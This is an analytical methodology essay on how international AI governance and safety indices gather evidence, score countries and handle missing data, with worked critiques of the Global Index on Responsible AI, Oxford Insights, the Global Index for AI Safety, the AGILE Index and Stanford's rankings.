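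A country could document every AI accident carefully and still have far too many, so the score for its reporting system belongs under government practice and shouldn't be labelled as a measure of harm. The incident counts can appear beside the score, unscored, with the source, the date of download and a note on whether they include hazards. If millions of people in a country use AI and its official reporting system has recorded nothing for two years, the compiler should check whether anyone is running the system.

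## Collecting evidence on what governments do

To learn what a government does about AI, an index compiler can hire a researcher in the country, have a central team read public sources, or send the government a questionnaire. Each method is used by at least one large index.

| | Local researchers | Central desk research | Government questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Global Index on Responsible AI, 135 countries | Government AI Readiness Index, 195 countries | OECD Digital Government Index, mostly rich countries |
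| Good at finding | Local-language documents and signs that a law is in use | Anything published or in an international dataset | Internal practice that nobody publishes |
| Tends to miss | Whatever one person doesn't find | Practice in secretive countries | Countries that don't answer |
| Who does the work | One researcher per country, plus reviewers | A small team | Officials with a stake in the score |

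### One researcher per country

For the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the Global Center on AI Governance hired one local expert in each of 135 countries. These experts gathered more than 68,000 data points, or about 500 per country, according to its press release for the launch, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The evidence dates from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. According to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), the first edition covered the two years before that, so the two editions together cover almost four years without a gap.

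The number of data points is a poor measure of how much the researchers learned. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000, perhaps because it includes entries that reviewers later rejected. A data point may also be as small as a date or a link.

The index has three pillars. AI Policy covers laws, policies and their implementation, Civil Society Engagement covers the work of groups outside government, and Enabling Conditions covers the wider setting. A compiler interested in government practice should use the AI Policy data rather than the total score, because active campaign groups would raise a government's total even when they are criticizing it. This should be possible because the Center planned to release all the evidence as open data.

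### How reviewers check the evidence

In the first edition, a regional hub approved or rejected the questionnaires from 15 countries before they reached the reviewers, as LIRNEasia describes. The second edition has ten regional hubs, according to the project description for the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Coordinators and global reviewers then check what the country researchers submit. The Global Center on AI Governance recruited all three groups through an open call that drew over 1,000 applicants, and describes a network of more than 150 people. If 135 of them were the country experts, perhaps 15 or 20 were left to coordinate and review, which would be seven to nine countries each. (Hub staff may have done some of this work too.)

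A reviewer can open a link and check that a law contains what the researcher claims. Reviewers are much less able to notice a document that the researcher never found, especially if it is in a language they can't read. Review therefore probably corrects undeserved credit more often than missing credit, so the index is more likely to understate the evidence of implementation than to overstate it.

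Using more people per country would help. The 2021 edition of the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, another country ranking, drew on more than 100 experts in almost 40 countries, but it rated 50 countries, so at least ten had no resident expert. If a compiler can't afford two researchers everywhere, having a second person repeat the work in ten or fifteen countries would at least show how often two people reach the same answer.

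### Separating a framework from its implementation

For each topic, the researchers record frameworks separately from their implementation. Frameworks include laws, strategies and guidelines. Evidence of implementation can include budgets, oversight bodies, training programmes, standards and consultations.

Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) describes both frameworks and implementation in Nigeria. The country's 2025 AI strategy is a framework that commits the government to improving AI literacy. The government's 3 Million Technical Talent programme, set up to train young people in AI and machine learning, is implementation. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 is a binding framework that requires a parent or guardian to consent before anyone processes a child's personal data, but the text of the Act can't show whether the regulator has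 ever checked that a company obtained consent.

The overall implementation rate of 55% is a share of cases, where a case is one topic in one country. The Global Center on AI Governance's published averages imply that about half of all cases are in the Global North, so the rate there must be around 65%, compared with 45% in the Global South. Even in rich countries, researchers found no sign of implementation for about a third of the frameworks.

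The standard for implementation seems fairly low, since a government could meet it by holding a consultation. This probably hasn't inflated the result much, because multi-stakeholder consultations appear only 31 times in the implementation record. A compiler should still ask for the type of evidence and give more credit for a working inspectorate than for a workshop.

A rate calculated only for countries with frameworks also misses governments that act without one. On AI literacy, 71 countries had a framework and 106 showed some activity, so at least 35 were active without a framework. The same could happen in safety. A medical regulator may inspect AI devices under a 1990s law that doesn't mention AI, and an index that looks for implementation only where it has found an AI framework would miss those inspections.

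Some of the published rates are also based on few cases. The researchers documented 170 cases in 39 African countries, and the Center reports that governments had implemented 65.52% of those on labour and skills. That percentage fits 19 cases out of 29. If those are the real counts, three overlooked documents would change the rate by ten points. A rate for a single country would be much less reliable, because the average country in the Global South has frameworks on 4.7 topics and one extra discovery would raise its implementation rate by about 20 points. An index can use the individual findings for each country, but shouldn't turn them into a national percentage.

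The average number of topics covered rose between editions from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The Center also revised its measurement framework over the same period. The first edition had 19 thematic areas, while Media Party (2026), a conference for journalists, lists 17 topics for the current project. Some of the growth may therefore come from new definitions or better searching, but probably not most of it, because governments have published many AI strategies since 2023.

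Much of this growth is in soft law, meaning non-binding strategies and guidelines. In the Global South, 78% of framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

### What the index means by safety

The definition of safety in the first edition is broad. Adams and Stone (2025), in *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative*, explain that AI safety concerns technical solutions which ensure that systems work reliably, cause no new harm and don't worsen existing risks. Accuracy includes correcting or removing wrong data, and reliability means that a system does its job over a given period with consistent, reproducible results. The researcher looks for three things:

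- legal frameworks on AI safety that set principles or requirements for accuracy and reliability
- government actions to promote AI safety and put such requirements into practice
- work by non-state actors, such as companies, universities, unions and campaign groups

The examples, all from Japan, show more clearly what gets credit. The example of a legal framework is a set of 2021 guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in industrial plants. The example of government action is work on AI standards, including hosting international meetings in Tokyo. For non-state actors, Adams and Stone describe how Fujitsu set up an outside advisory committee on AI ethics and later an ethics and governance office.

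None of these activities involves testing whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a weapon or can evade human control. They are still worthwhile, because a faulty AI system in a chemical plant could kill people. The definition also counts drafting a bill as a government action, so the actions recorded in the first edition did not always change anything outside a ministry.

Even with this broad definition, few countries qualified. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, reports that 38 of the first edition's 138 countries had taken steps on safety, accuracy and reliability, and that 34 had frameworks for technical safety and security standards.

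For the second edition of its index, the Global Center on AI Governance calls safety and security one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, but says that much of the activity concerns technical safeguards and that human harms get too little attention. Only 49 countries have frameworks on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. Someone worried mainly about frontier models might object instead that few of the technical safeguards apply to those models. Both groups can use the data if the compiler records technical safeguards and protections against human harms as separate indicators.

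### Governments' own use of AI

About 24 countries (18%) require disclosure of government AI systems, the weakest result of any indicator in the index. Frameworks on transparency and explainability are the most common, and 58% of countries have one. At least 40% of countries therefore have rules or guidance on AI transparency but don't require public bodies to disclose their own systems.

Lack of disclosure is both a finding about a government and a gap in the data. If a welfare agency doesn't have to disclose that it uses software to flag claimants for investigation, a local researcher may learn of it only from a lawsuit or a persistent journalist.

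This affects another of the Center's findings, that there is credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. The Center names Kenya, Ghana and Uganda as African countries with documented cases of AI that poses an unacceptable risk. Kenya and Ghana also have the third and fourth highest scores in Africa. Their governments may be unusually willing to misuse AI, but it seems at least as likely that people there are freer to document it. As with incident counts, deducting points for known misuse would reward governments that hide it well.

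A disclosure requirement is safer to score because the compiler can check the result. If the law requires a public register, the compiler can count the systems it lists and see when it was last updated. A register with two entries from 2023 suggests that the requirement is mostly not followed.

### Delay and cost

The second edition came out on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria reported, just over nine months after its evidence window closed. According to Media Party, the researchers contribute data every two years. If the third edition appears in July 2028, the newest evidence in the second will be 33 months old by then. The current data already does not cover New York's new enforcement unit or the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which started in August 2026.

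In *Invitation to Collaborate*, Adeleke, the Center's executive director, asked research organisations in Europe and North America to commit about 20 hours to training, then 40 to 60 hours to data collection and review. If every country took that long, the total would be 8,100 to 10,800 hours, or about five years of full-time work, not counting the time of coordinators, reviewers and central staff.

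With about 500 data points per country, 40 to 60 hours comes to five to seven minutes each on average. This is enough time to record a link and tick a box, but not to interview an official about what happened after a law passed. Many data points must have taken seconds, which would leave longer for the difficult ones. Even so, the schedule left little time for phone calls, which researchers are most likely to need when collecting evidence of implementation.

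In its invitation, the Center offered no pay to European and North American partners because it gave priority to funding researchers elsewhere. Unpaid researchers might stop searching sooner, which would lower their countries' scores. If this happened, the effect can't have been very large, because all of the top ten countries are European.

The survey's funding is uncertain. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) lists the United States Agency for International Development among the funders of the first edition, but the Center doesn't name the agency among the funders of the second. A compiler who relies on another organization's grant-funded survey should plan for a year when it isn't published.

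An index that needs only safety data could collect it for much less. Six questions would be about a sixth as many as the Global Index's 38 indicators, so a local researcher might need only a day or so per country, plus training. At that cost, it would be realistic to use two researchers per country or to update the data every year.

### Desk research at Oxford Insights

Oxford Insights covers 195 countries, 60 more than the Global Index, with a much smaller team. Iida and colleagues credit 15 researchers, or one for every 13 countries. With 69 indicators per country, their index has 13,455 values to fill, and a team that size can fill them only by relying on published documents and existing datasets.

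The 2025 edition adds the Resilience pillar and also changes what the index assesses. Earlier editions covered how ready governments were to use AI in public services, while this one covers how far they can use it to benefit the public by any means. Iida and colleagues argue that managing AI's harms is part of a government's role and that the earlier focus on public services left it out.

The 69 indicators fall into 14 dimensions, and the material on safety is in at least two pillars, Resilience and Governance. Resilience combines security risks with the wider strains of adopting AI. Governance covers the principles a government sets to protect people's rights, how it applies them in the public sector, and how it supports compliance with regulation. Using only the Resilience score would miss many of the rules, while using both scores would bring in much that is unrelated to safety. It makes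 more sense to pick out the individual safety indicators and trace each to its original source, to avoid counting the same fact twice.

Iida and colleagues treat law and soft law as alternative ways to reach similar goals, because governments work in different political systems. The Global Index, by contrast, records whether each framework is binding. The first approach has merit, since a voluntary programme with money and staff can achieve more than a law that nobody enforces. But a company can ignore a guideline when it becomes inconvenient, which is when safety rules matter most. Recording the type of instrument and the evidence of implementation separately lets readers apply either view.

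China rose from 23rd in Oxford Insights' 2024 ranking to 8th in 2025, but the question and the framework changed between the two editions, so the rise doesn't measure one year's progress. Oxford Insights also replaced its December 2025 report with a new version in January 2026, so anyone using the data should note which version they downloaded.

### China's score and the limits of public evidence

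Iida and colleagues warn that China's position probably understates its capabilities. They attribute this to limited transparency about government initiatives, restricted access to data on how organisations use AI, and a domestic technology industry that operates largely apart from Western platforms and standards.

This is convincing for AI readiness, because the score can be compared with other evidence. China published as many AI research papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the EU combined, and its leading models perform about as well as Western ones. Someone who sees those results alongside a middling score on government data can reasonably conclude that the data is incomplete.

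Applying the same correction to safety would be a mistake. The security assessments that Chinese regulators keep private could raise or lower the country's score, and papers and strong models don't indicate which. Limited transparency therefore only makes China's score for safety practice less certain.

A local expert only partly solves this. The Global Index had one in China, who could read Chinese documents that a team in Oxford might miss, but not documents that the government keeps secret. China scored 43.58 out of 100, fifth in Asia and slightly below Nigeria.

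A government can score low for reasons other than neglect. Stanford HAI cautions that low scores in the first edition of the Global Index often reflected an early stage of AI use or limited capacity to write AI-specific frameworks. A country where few agencies use AI has less to regulate, and its government may reasonably have spent its money on other priorities.

### Governments that don't answer

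Officials know things that outsiders can't look up, such as how many people work on AI oversight or how many complaints they investigated last year. The obvious way to get this information is to send governments a questionnaire, but this works only if they reply.

The OECD's Digital Government Index, which scores governments on how well they use digital technology, relies on survey answers from officials. It has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States, two of the largest economies in the OECD. An AI safety index built on a similar survey could easily have the same gaps, and a government that expected a poor score would be tempted to leave questions unanswered.

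UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in December 2022, also lacks data on many major countries. Governments take part voluntarily, and UNESCO reports on each country's legal frameworks, infrastructure, education and other conditions. Stanford HAI found that most of the main AI-producing countries, including the United States, China and much of Western Europe, had not participated. Participants were mainly in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South and Southeast Asia. The programme exists to help countries at an earlier stage, so these gaps are no great failing, but they make the results unsuitable for a world ranking.

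Other compilers scored both Germany and the United States despite the two countries' missing answers, because researchers who work from public evidence don't need a government's permission. Germany is sixth in the Global Index, and the United States is first in Oxford Insights' index.

The compilers could combine these methods by first filling in each country's questionnaire from public documents, then sending it to the government and asking for corrections with proof. Governments could add internal evidence, and any that didn't reply would still have a score based on the public documents. Officials might also be more willing to correct a draft than to fill in an empty form, particularly if the draft was unflattering. The compilers would have to publish which answers came from the government, because a ministry that reports its own staffing has a reason to overstate it.

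### AI safety institutes

Lists of which countries have an AI safety institute contain errors, even though this seems like the easiest fact in the area to collect. Stanford HAI's 2026 list describes the Canadian and South Korean institutes as still in development, although both governments launched theirs in November 2024. It names France's institute as Current AI, a partnership that funds public-interest AI, instead of INESIA, the French government's evaluation body. It also lists the American institute under its old name, although the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its priorities.

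A compiler could correct all of these errors in an afternoon. The more serious problem is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show what an institute can do. A useful indicator would cover its budget, its access to models and the tests it has completed. *Assuring AI in 2025* (Cortés, Yoshinaga et al., 2025), written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, gives an overview of the institutes' activities and is a reasonable place to start.

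Budgets are public in some countries but hard to compare. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the American one. The British figure was start-up money and the American one covered a single year, so they can't be used to compare annual spending. Singapore made an existing research centre its AI safety institute, and the centre's budget also pays for other work. An index would need annual spending on AI testing and research, for the same year in each country.

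The institutes' access to models depends mostly on agreements with companies. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major new models before and after release. The British institute has also relied on developers' cooperation. It isn't clear from the press releases how long the testers get, whether they can see a version without safeguards, or whether a developer can object to publication. A compiler could ask the institutes directly, and a refusal to answer would also be worth recording.

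Of the three, completed tests are the closest to practice. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In autumn 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without an agreement because anyone could download them. An institute in a country without a frontier developer, such as Kenya or Brazil, could likewise test an open model in the languages its citizens speak, and an index could give it credit for doing so.

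A count of published tests will be too low, since institutes keep some results confidential for good reasons. Whoever compiles the index could fill part of the gap by collecting every mention of an institute's tests in developers' system cards, such as the British institute's attack simulation with Claude Opus 4.7. The cards have their own bias, because a company may prefer to leave out a test that went badly.

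A count of tests would also need a rule about size, or an institute could raise its score by running a standard set of questions on forty small models. One option is to count only tests for which the institute has published the model version, the dangers it tested for and at least a summary of the results. Many countries that get a "yes" for having an institute might then score zero for the year.

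## Turning the evidence into a country score

Compilers have to turn the evidence on companies, laws, incidents and governments into one number per country. The *Global Index for AI Safety* is a useful example because it covers only safety and its compilers published enough detail for outsiders to redo parts of the calculation. Yi Zeng's team released it in February 2025 on behalf of four Chinese research bodies, including a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the work.

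The United States came first of the 40 countries with 76.0 points out of 100, ahead of the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Scores dropped sharply between the Netherlands in 12th place (40.2) and Argentina in 13th (27.9). Peru came last with 15.8.

### The twelve dimensions

The six pillars contain 12 dimensions, which draw on these sources:

| Pillar | Dimension | Source |
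|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity | The International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index |
| | AI incidents | The OECD's incident monitor |
| Institutions | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws | Search of public information |
| | Technical and policy frameworks | Search of public information |
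| Research | Safety papers | A computer science bibliography, filtered with keywords and the AI model DeepSeek-R1 |
| | Safety patents | World Intellectual Property Organization records, filtered with keywords |
| International participation | Government | Ten declarations, pledges and meetings, shared among these three dimensions |
| | Industry | |
| | Academia and civil society | |
| Existential safety | Government planning | The team's assessment of national strategies |
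| | Industry planning | The Future of Life Institute's 2024 company grades |

Some of these sources are only loosely related to safety practice. Three of the ten international activities are meetings in the same series of expert dialogues, and two concern military AI. Norway's only credit is for the Statement on AI Risk, which individuals signed, so it reflects the views of a few Norwegians more than anything their government did.

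The team does not publish the weights of the six pillars. The calculations below assume equal weights, because the team takes a simple average of the pillars in its broader AGILE Index.

### A pillar that stops at 40

The existential-safety pillar combines two scores:

$$\text{pillar score} = 0.6 \times \text{government planning} + 0.4 \times \text{industry planning}$$

Zeng's team found no government with a strategy for existential risks from AI, so the first term is zero for all 40 countries. A country whose companies had perfect grades could therefore score at most 40 out of 100.

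The actual scores must be much lower. The industry grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which graded six companies on their plans for keeping very advanced AI safe and under human control:

| Country in the index | Company | Grade | Points on the institute's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | D+ | 1.3 |
| | OpenAI | D- | 0.7 |
| | xAI | F | 0 |
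| | Meta | F | 0 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | D | 1.0 |
| China | Zhipu AI | F | 0 |

An A is worth 4.0 points. If that counts as 100, Google DeepMind's D becomes 25, and the British pillar score is 0.4 × 25 = 10. China gets zero because its only graded company failed. The other 37 countries had no graded company, and they get the same score as China if missing grades count as zero.

China's result also depends on which Chinese company the institute chose. It selected companies that it expected to build the most powerful models by 2025, and added Zhipu AI to make the list more representative of the world. It did not grade DeepSeek or Alibaba that year.

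No government has made a plan, so giving plans 60% of the pillar takes the same number of points from every country and doesn't by itself change their order. It does reduce the influence of the company grades, and it leaves room to reward the first government that makes a plan, although the team doesn't specify what a plan would have to contain.

Every country did badly on this pillar, but you can't see that from the overall score. The United States got almost nothing from it and still reached 76.0, so it must have averaged about 90 on the other five pillars. A reader who sees only the total could easily conclude that the country is three quarters of the way to being ready.

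Using the Future of Life Institute's newer grades, from July 2026, would hardly help. The United Kingdom would still have a D and China an F. France would gain its first graded company, which failed, and 36 countries would still have no graded company.

### Four American grades and no stated rule

The United States has four grades, and Zeng's team lists them without explaining how it combined them. The choice matters more than one might expect:

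| Rule | Combined grade out of 100 | American pillar score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best company | 32.5 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Average | 12.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Median | 8.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Worst company | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The United States leads the United Kingdom by 1.4 points overall. If the team used the best grade, switching to the average would almost erase that lead, and switching to the worst grade would put the United Kingdom first. If the team used the average, the United States would stay ahead under any of the four rules.

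When the subject is existential risk, there is a good argument for using the worst company's grade, though an average may seem more natural. If one company loses control of a dangerous system, its competitors' caution doesn't help much. The drawback is that a country with many developers is more likely to have a bad one, so it would tend to score lower than a country with a single mediocre company. Compilers should publish whichever rule they choose. Listing the individual grades beside the result, as Zeng's team did, lets readers try other rules.

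### Which country gets Google DeepMind?

Zeng's team counts Google DeepMind's grade for the United Kingdom. The company has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American. If the grade went to the owner's country instead, the United Kingdom would have no graded company, and its score would fall by about 1.7 points to 72.9, only 0.2 ahead of China. The American average would rise slightly, because DeepMind's D is better than the average of the other four American grades.

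There are at least four ways to assign a company to a country:

| Assign by | Google DeepMind counts for | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | United Kingdom | Easy to look up | A foreign owner may make the important decisions |
| Owner | United States | Follows ultimate control | Ignores the country where much of the work happens |
| Place of development | Several countries | Closest to where staff build and test models | Companies rarely publish a breakdown |
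| Place of use | Most of the world | Shows who is exposed to the product | Usage figures are scarce |

Assigning grades by place of use would fill nearly all the blanks. Peru, for instance, could get the average grade of the models Peruvians use, weighted by usage. But people in most countries use models from the same few companies, so the scores would be very similar. They would also measure exposure to foreign companies, which a government can influence only a little.

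For company conduct, headquarters is probably the best default, provided the compiler also publishes the result by owner. Applying one rule consistently matters more than which rule is chosen. According to the institute, all six companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, yet the participation table gives the United Kingdom no credit for them, probably because Google signed for the whole group. The index therefore counts Google DeepMind as British for its grade but not for its pledge.

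The incident data follows yet another rule, because the OECD's monitor records the country where an event happened. In August 2026, the OECD listed Meta's failure to block deepfake scam advertisements under Poland and election misinformation from four American chatbots under Brazil. In an index built like this one, such events would lower the Polish and Brazilian scores but not the American one, while any credit for the companies' safety planning would go to the United States.

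### Losing points for recorded incidents

More recorded incidents mean a lower score on the governance environment pillar. Zeng's team explains that a low score there indicates "more exposed safety issues and more governance pressure". The team adds this score to a total for readiness, but a country can have many problems and still be prepared for them. The scoring would be reasonable if the pillar stood alone as a measure of how much trouble a country faces.

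For the method, the team refers to its AGILE Index, and Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, give the basic formula:

$$\text{score} = 50 + 25 \times \frac{\text{value} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A country with an average number of incidents at first gets 50, and one that is two standard deviations above the average gets 100. The researchers raise scores below 0 to 0 and lower scores above 100 to 100. They repeat the calculation after setting aside part of the list, so that a few countries with huge totals don't leave all the others with nearly the same score. For incidents, they then subtract the score from 100, so more incidents mean a lower score.

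Suppose the average is 100 incidents and the standard deviation is 200. In a single round of this calculation, a country with 500 incidents would score 0 and a country with none would score 62.5. The second country would get its higher score even if nobody there was looking for incidents.

The AGILE results show how this can mislead. Wealthy countries average 71 on the governance environment pillar and other countries average 72, even though wealthy countries generally do better on overall governance, one of the pillar's two dimensions. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poorer countries' slight advantage to "lower AI risk exposure", but it could just as well come from less reporting.

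### Argentina's safety institution

Zeng's team lists safety institutions in nine countries. Eight of them hold the top eight places in the ranking. The other is Argentina, for which the team lists the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security.

The Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024) created the unit to fight crime. It lists 11 functions, including patrolling social media, using facial recognition on live camera footage, predicting crimes from past data, flying drones and defusing explosives with robots. Detecting cyberattacks is the closest to AI safety, but none of the functions involves testing an AI system or making one safer. The resolution states that creating the unit requires no spending.

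It isn't clear that the unit does much. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports the ministry's answers to two freedom of information requests. In June 2025, the ministry said it was still drawing up the unit's internal rules. In February 2026, it said that four of the five federal security forces had no active systems or records relating to the unit. Amnesty also points out that the resolution mentions no external oversight or human rights assessment.

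Critics had raised concerns about the unit from the start. International IDEA's *A new AI unit sparks fears of civil rights violations* (2024) flagged it as a development to watch, and the AI Incident Database holds a copy of The Guardian's *Argentina will use AI to 'predict future crimes'* (2024). In August 2026, the OECD's monitor listed Argentina's wider use of AI for mass surveillance as an incident. An updated index could therefore reward Argentina for having the unit and penalise it for the surveillance programme the unit belongs to.

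Comparing Argentina with Denmark and Peru suggests roughly how much the unit helped Argentina's ranking. None of the three has a listed law or framework, credit for international participation or a graded company, and Denmark and Peru also have no listed institution. Argentina scored 27.9, Denmark 19.1 and Peru 15.8. Some of the difference may come from cybersecurity, incidents or research, but Denmark is unlikely to be far behind Argentina on cybersecurity or research.

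If the institutions pillar counts for a sixth of the total, the unit could be worth up to 16.7 points. This is what would happen to Argentina without it:

| Unit's score on the institutions pillar | Argentina's total without the unit | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23.7 | 26th |
| 50 | 19.6 | 35th |
| 100 | 11.2 | 40th |

The middle row looks most plausible, because it would leave Argentina close to Denmark. The unit probably explains most of Argentina's lead over the countries at the bottom, and it's hard to see how Argentina could have come 13th without it.

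Part of the problem may be that the Spanish word *seguridad*, like the Chinese *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. But Zeng's team also presents the unit as an example of the "diverse approaches" countries are taking, so it may have included it deliberately. A compiler could exclude police units that only use AI by requiring that a safety institution test AI systems or study their risks.

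### The builders' case

Zeng's team says the AGILE Index is meant to help countries recognise their deficiencies and learn from each other, and that it "does not seek to categorize countries as either paragons or laggards". The World Economic Forum similarly argues, in discussing the AGILE Index, that such an index is more valuable for revealing gaps than for ranking countries.

The index does this fairly well in places. A Danish official can quickly see that Denmark took part in none of the ten international activities. The finding that no government has a plan for existential risks may be more useful than any of the 40 countries' total scores, and it required checking every country. The index also doesn't crudely favour China, which paid for the work. The United States and the United Kingdom both rank above China, and China gets no points for its company's safety planning.

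The team also published its lists of institutions, laws and frameworks, which many compilers don't do. This makes mistakes easy to find. The American entry under AI safety laws is S.754, a cybersecurity bill from 2015. South Korea's entry also appears to be a bill, judging by its title. The main text names New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand. The appendix also shows both for Singapore, which the main text leaves out.

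The chart of overall scores is harder to reconcile with the stated aim, because it ranks the countries and reports their scores to one decimal place. Only 5.1 points separate Argentina in 13th place from Norway in 28th, so a small change in method could move a country many places. If the purpose is to show each country its gaps, the 12 dimension scores would do that without a total.

### The AGILE Index

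The AGILE Index 2025 covers AI governance in general, with 43 indicators in four pillars. It assesses 40 countries, up from 14 in the previous edition, and treats several of the same kinds of data differently:

| | Global Index for AI Safety | AGILE Index 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | One source | Four sources; totals and totals relative to GDP |
| Institutions | Named AI safety bodies | Whether the country has any AI governance body |
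| Research | Safety papers and patents | Safety papers, also as a share of all AI papers |
| International participation | Ten activities, including some by companies and academics | Nine government activities, plus work on technical standards |
| Companies | Safety grades | Number of large AI systems, with no safety grades |

Dividing incidents by GDP helps because it adjusts for the size of a country's economy, but GDP is only a rough guide to how much people use AI. The AGILE Index assigns each large AI system to the country of the main organisation behind it. The United Kingdom has 5.33% of the 375 systems, or about 20. Each system adds to its country's score for AI development, whether or not anyone tested it for safety.

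Participation results depend on which activities an index counts. Five countries, including Denmark and Argentina, took part in none of the ten activities on the safety index's list. Every country took part in at least one activity on the AGILE list, because that list includes widely supported agreements such as the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which all 40 countries except Russia signed.

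Simple averaging also produces some odd weights. Incidents are one of two dimensions in their pillar, so they count for 12.5% of the total. Legislation is one of seven dimensions in its pillar, so it counts for about 3.6%. A country's incident record therefore counts three and a half times as much as all its AI laws. This ratio results from the number of dimensions in each pillar, even if nobody chose it.

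In 2025, China overtook the United States for first place. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American drop mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, citing the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety as an example. They write that the United States is now drafting new legislation and so scores lower on the indicator. Yet their methodology appendix uses the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive AI law in force, which earns full marks.

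Under their scoring rules, a country with a draft law instead of a law in force scores 50 points lower on one of three legislation indicators. Averaging across indicators, dimensions and pillars reduces that difference to about 0.6 points in the overall score. If that was enough to decide first place, the two countries were practically tied.

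## Handling missing data

Only three of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* had a graded company, and the other 37 probably scored zero for industry planning. Under Stanford's method, those 37 would have received the median of the known scores. If the known scores were 25 for the United Kingdom, 12.5 for the United States (the average of its four companies) and 0 for China, Peru would have scored 12.5, higher than China, because Peru had no AI company to grade.

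A compiler who lacks data for an indicator can enter a zero or an estimate, leave the indicator out, use a proxy, lower the indicator's weight, restrict the index to countries with data, or publish the figures without a ranking. The right choice depends mostly on why the data is missing.

### Stanford's procedure

Fattorini and colleagues rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100. They then take weighted averages, first within each pillar and then across the pillars:

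$$p_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\, x_{ijk}}{\sum_i w_{ij}} \qquad\qquad V_k = \frac{\sum_j W_j\, p_{jk}}{\sum_j W_j}$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ is country $k$'s rescaled score on indicator $i$ in pillar $j$, $p_{jk}$ is its score on that pillar, and $V_k$ is its total. The weights $w$ and $W$ run from 0 to 10.

The formulas only work if every cell has a number. When a country has no value for an indicator, the team enters that year's median across all countries. When no country has a value, the team drops the indicator for that year and shares its weight among the others in proportion.

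For example, there was no 2023 data on exports of semiconductor parts, which normally make up 27% of the Infrastructure pillar. Sharing that weight proportionally among the other three indicators would raise supercomputers from 24% of the pillar to 33%, computing capacity from 27% to 37%, and internet speed from 22% to 30%. A country's infrastructure score could therefore change between 2022 and 2023 even if nothing in the country changed. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that gaps like this complicate comparisons over time.

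The median rule can also give countries credit for things they don't have. Only 15 of the 36 countries had a value for the number of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) in 2023. If the team applied its rule as written, the other 21 got the median of those 15, although many of them had probably built none. A similar indicator, the number of notable machine learning models, has data for all 36 countries, presumably because the team counted "none" as zero. A country with no models may therefore get a zero on one indicator and the median on the other.

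The default weights are the medians of what the four senior team members proposed. The appendix gives the pillar weights and the reasons for them:

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | None given for the pillar |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Needs more data on adoption |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Lacks data on, for example, data centres |
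| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | Lacks data on, for example, AI budgets |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | May overlap with research and development |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | Favours English-speaking countries |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Less relevant than other pillars |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | One indicator, with low coverage |

The main text instead attributes the low weight on Responsible AI, which the team considered relatively important, to limited coverage. Yet the coverage table shows data for 100% of countries on all six of the pillar's indicators in every year from 2019. This is probably because a country with no papers at a conference is recorded as zero rather than as missing. The team seems to use "limited coverage" to mean that the data represents some countries better than others. Both reasons for the low weight make sense, but better data would fix only the coverage.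 The overlap would remain as long as the pillar counts research papers.

### An example with six measured countries

Suppose an index of 36 countries has an indicator for how thoroughly developers test their models before release, and only six countries have data. Their scores are 100, 80, 60, 50, 40 and 0.

The median score of the six assessed countries is halfway between 60 and 50, so filling in missing scores with the median gives the other 30 countries 55. The mean is also 55, so using it would give the same result. Either method ranks the 30 unassessed countries above three of the six assessed ones. Filling in zero instead ties all 30 with the lowest-scoring assessed country.

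If this indicator is a whole pillar with 2 of the index's 40 weight points, it counts for 5% of the total:

| | Testing score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| The six measured countries | 100, 80, 60, 50, 40, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 0 |
| The other 30, using the median | 55 | 2.75 |
| The other 30, using zero | 0 | 0 |

The choice of how to handle missing data changes the totals of the 30 countries without data by 2.75 points. It can't change the order of those 30 countries, because they all gain the same amount, but it can move them past the six countries with data. In Stanford's 2023 ranking, Singapore was tenth with 18.15 points. Another 2.75 points would have put it seventh, ahead of South Korea with 20.48, if no other country had gained points.

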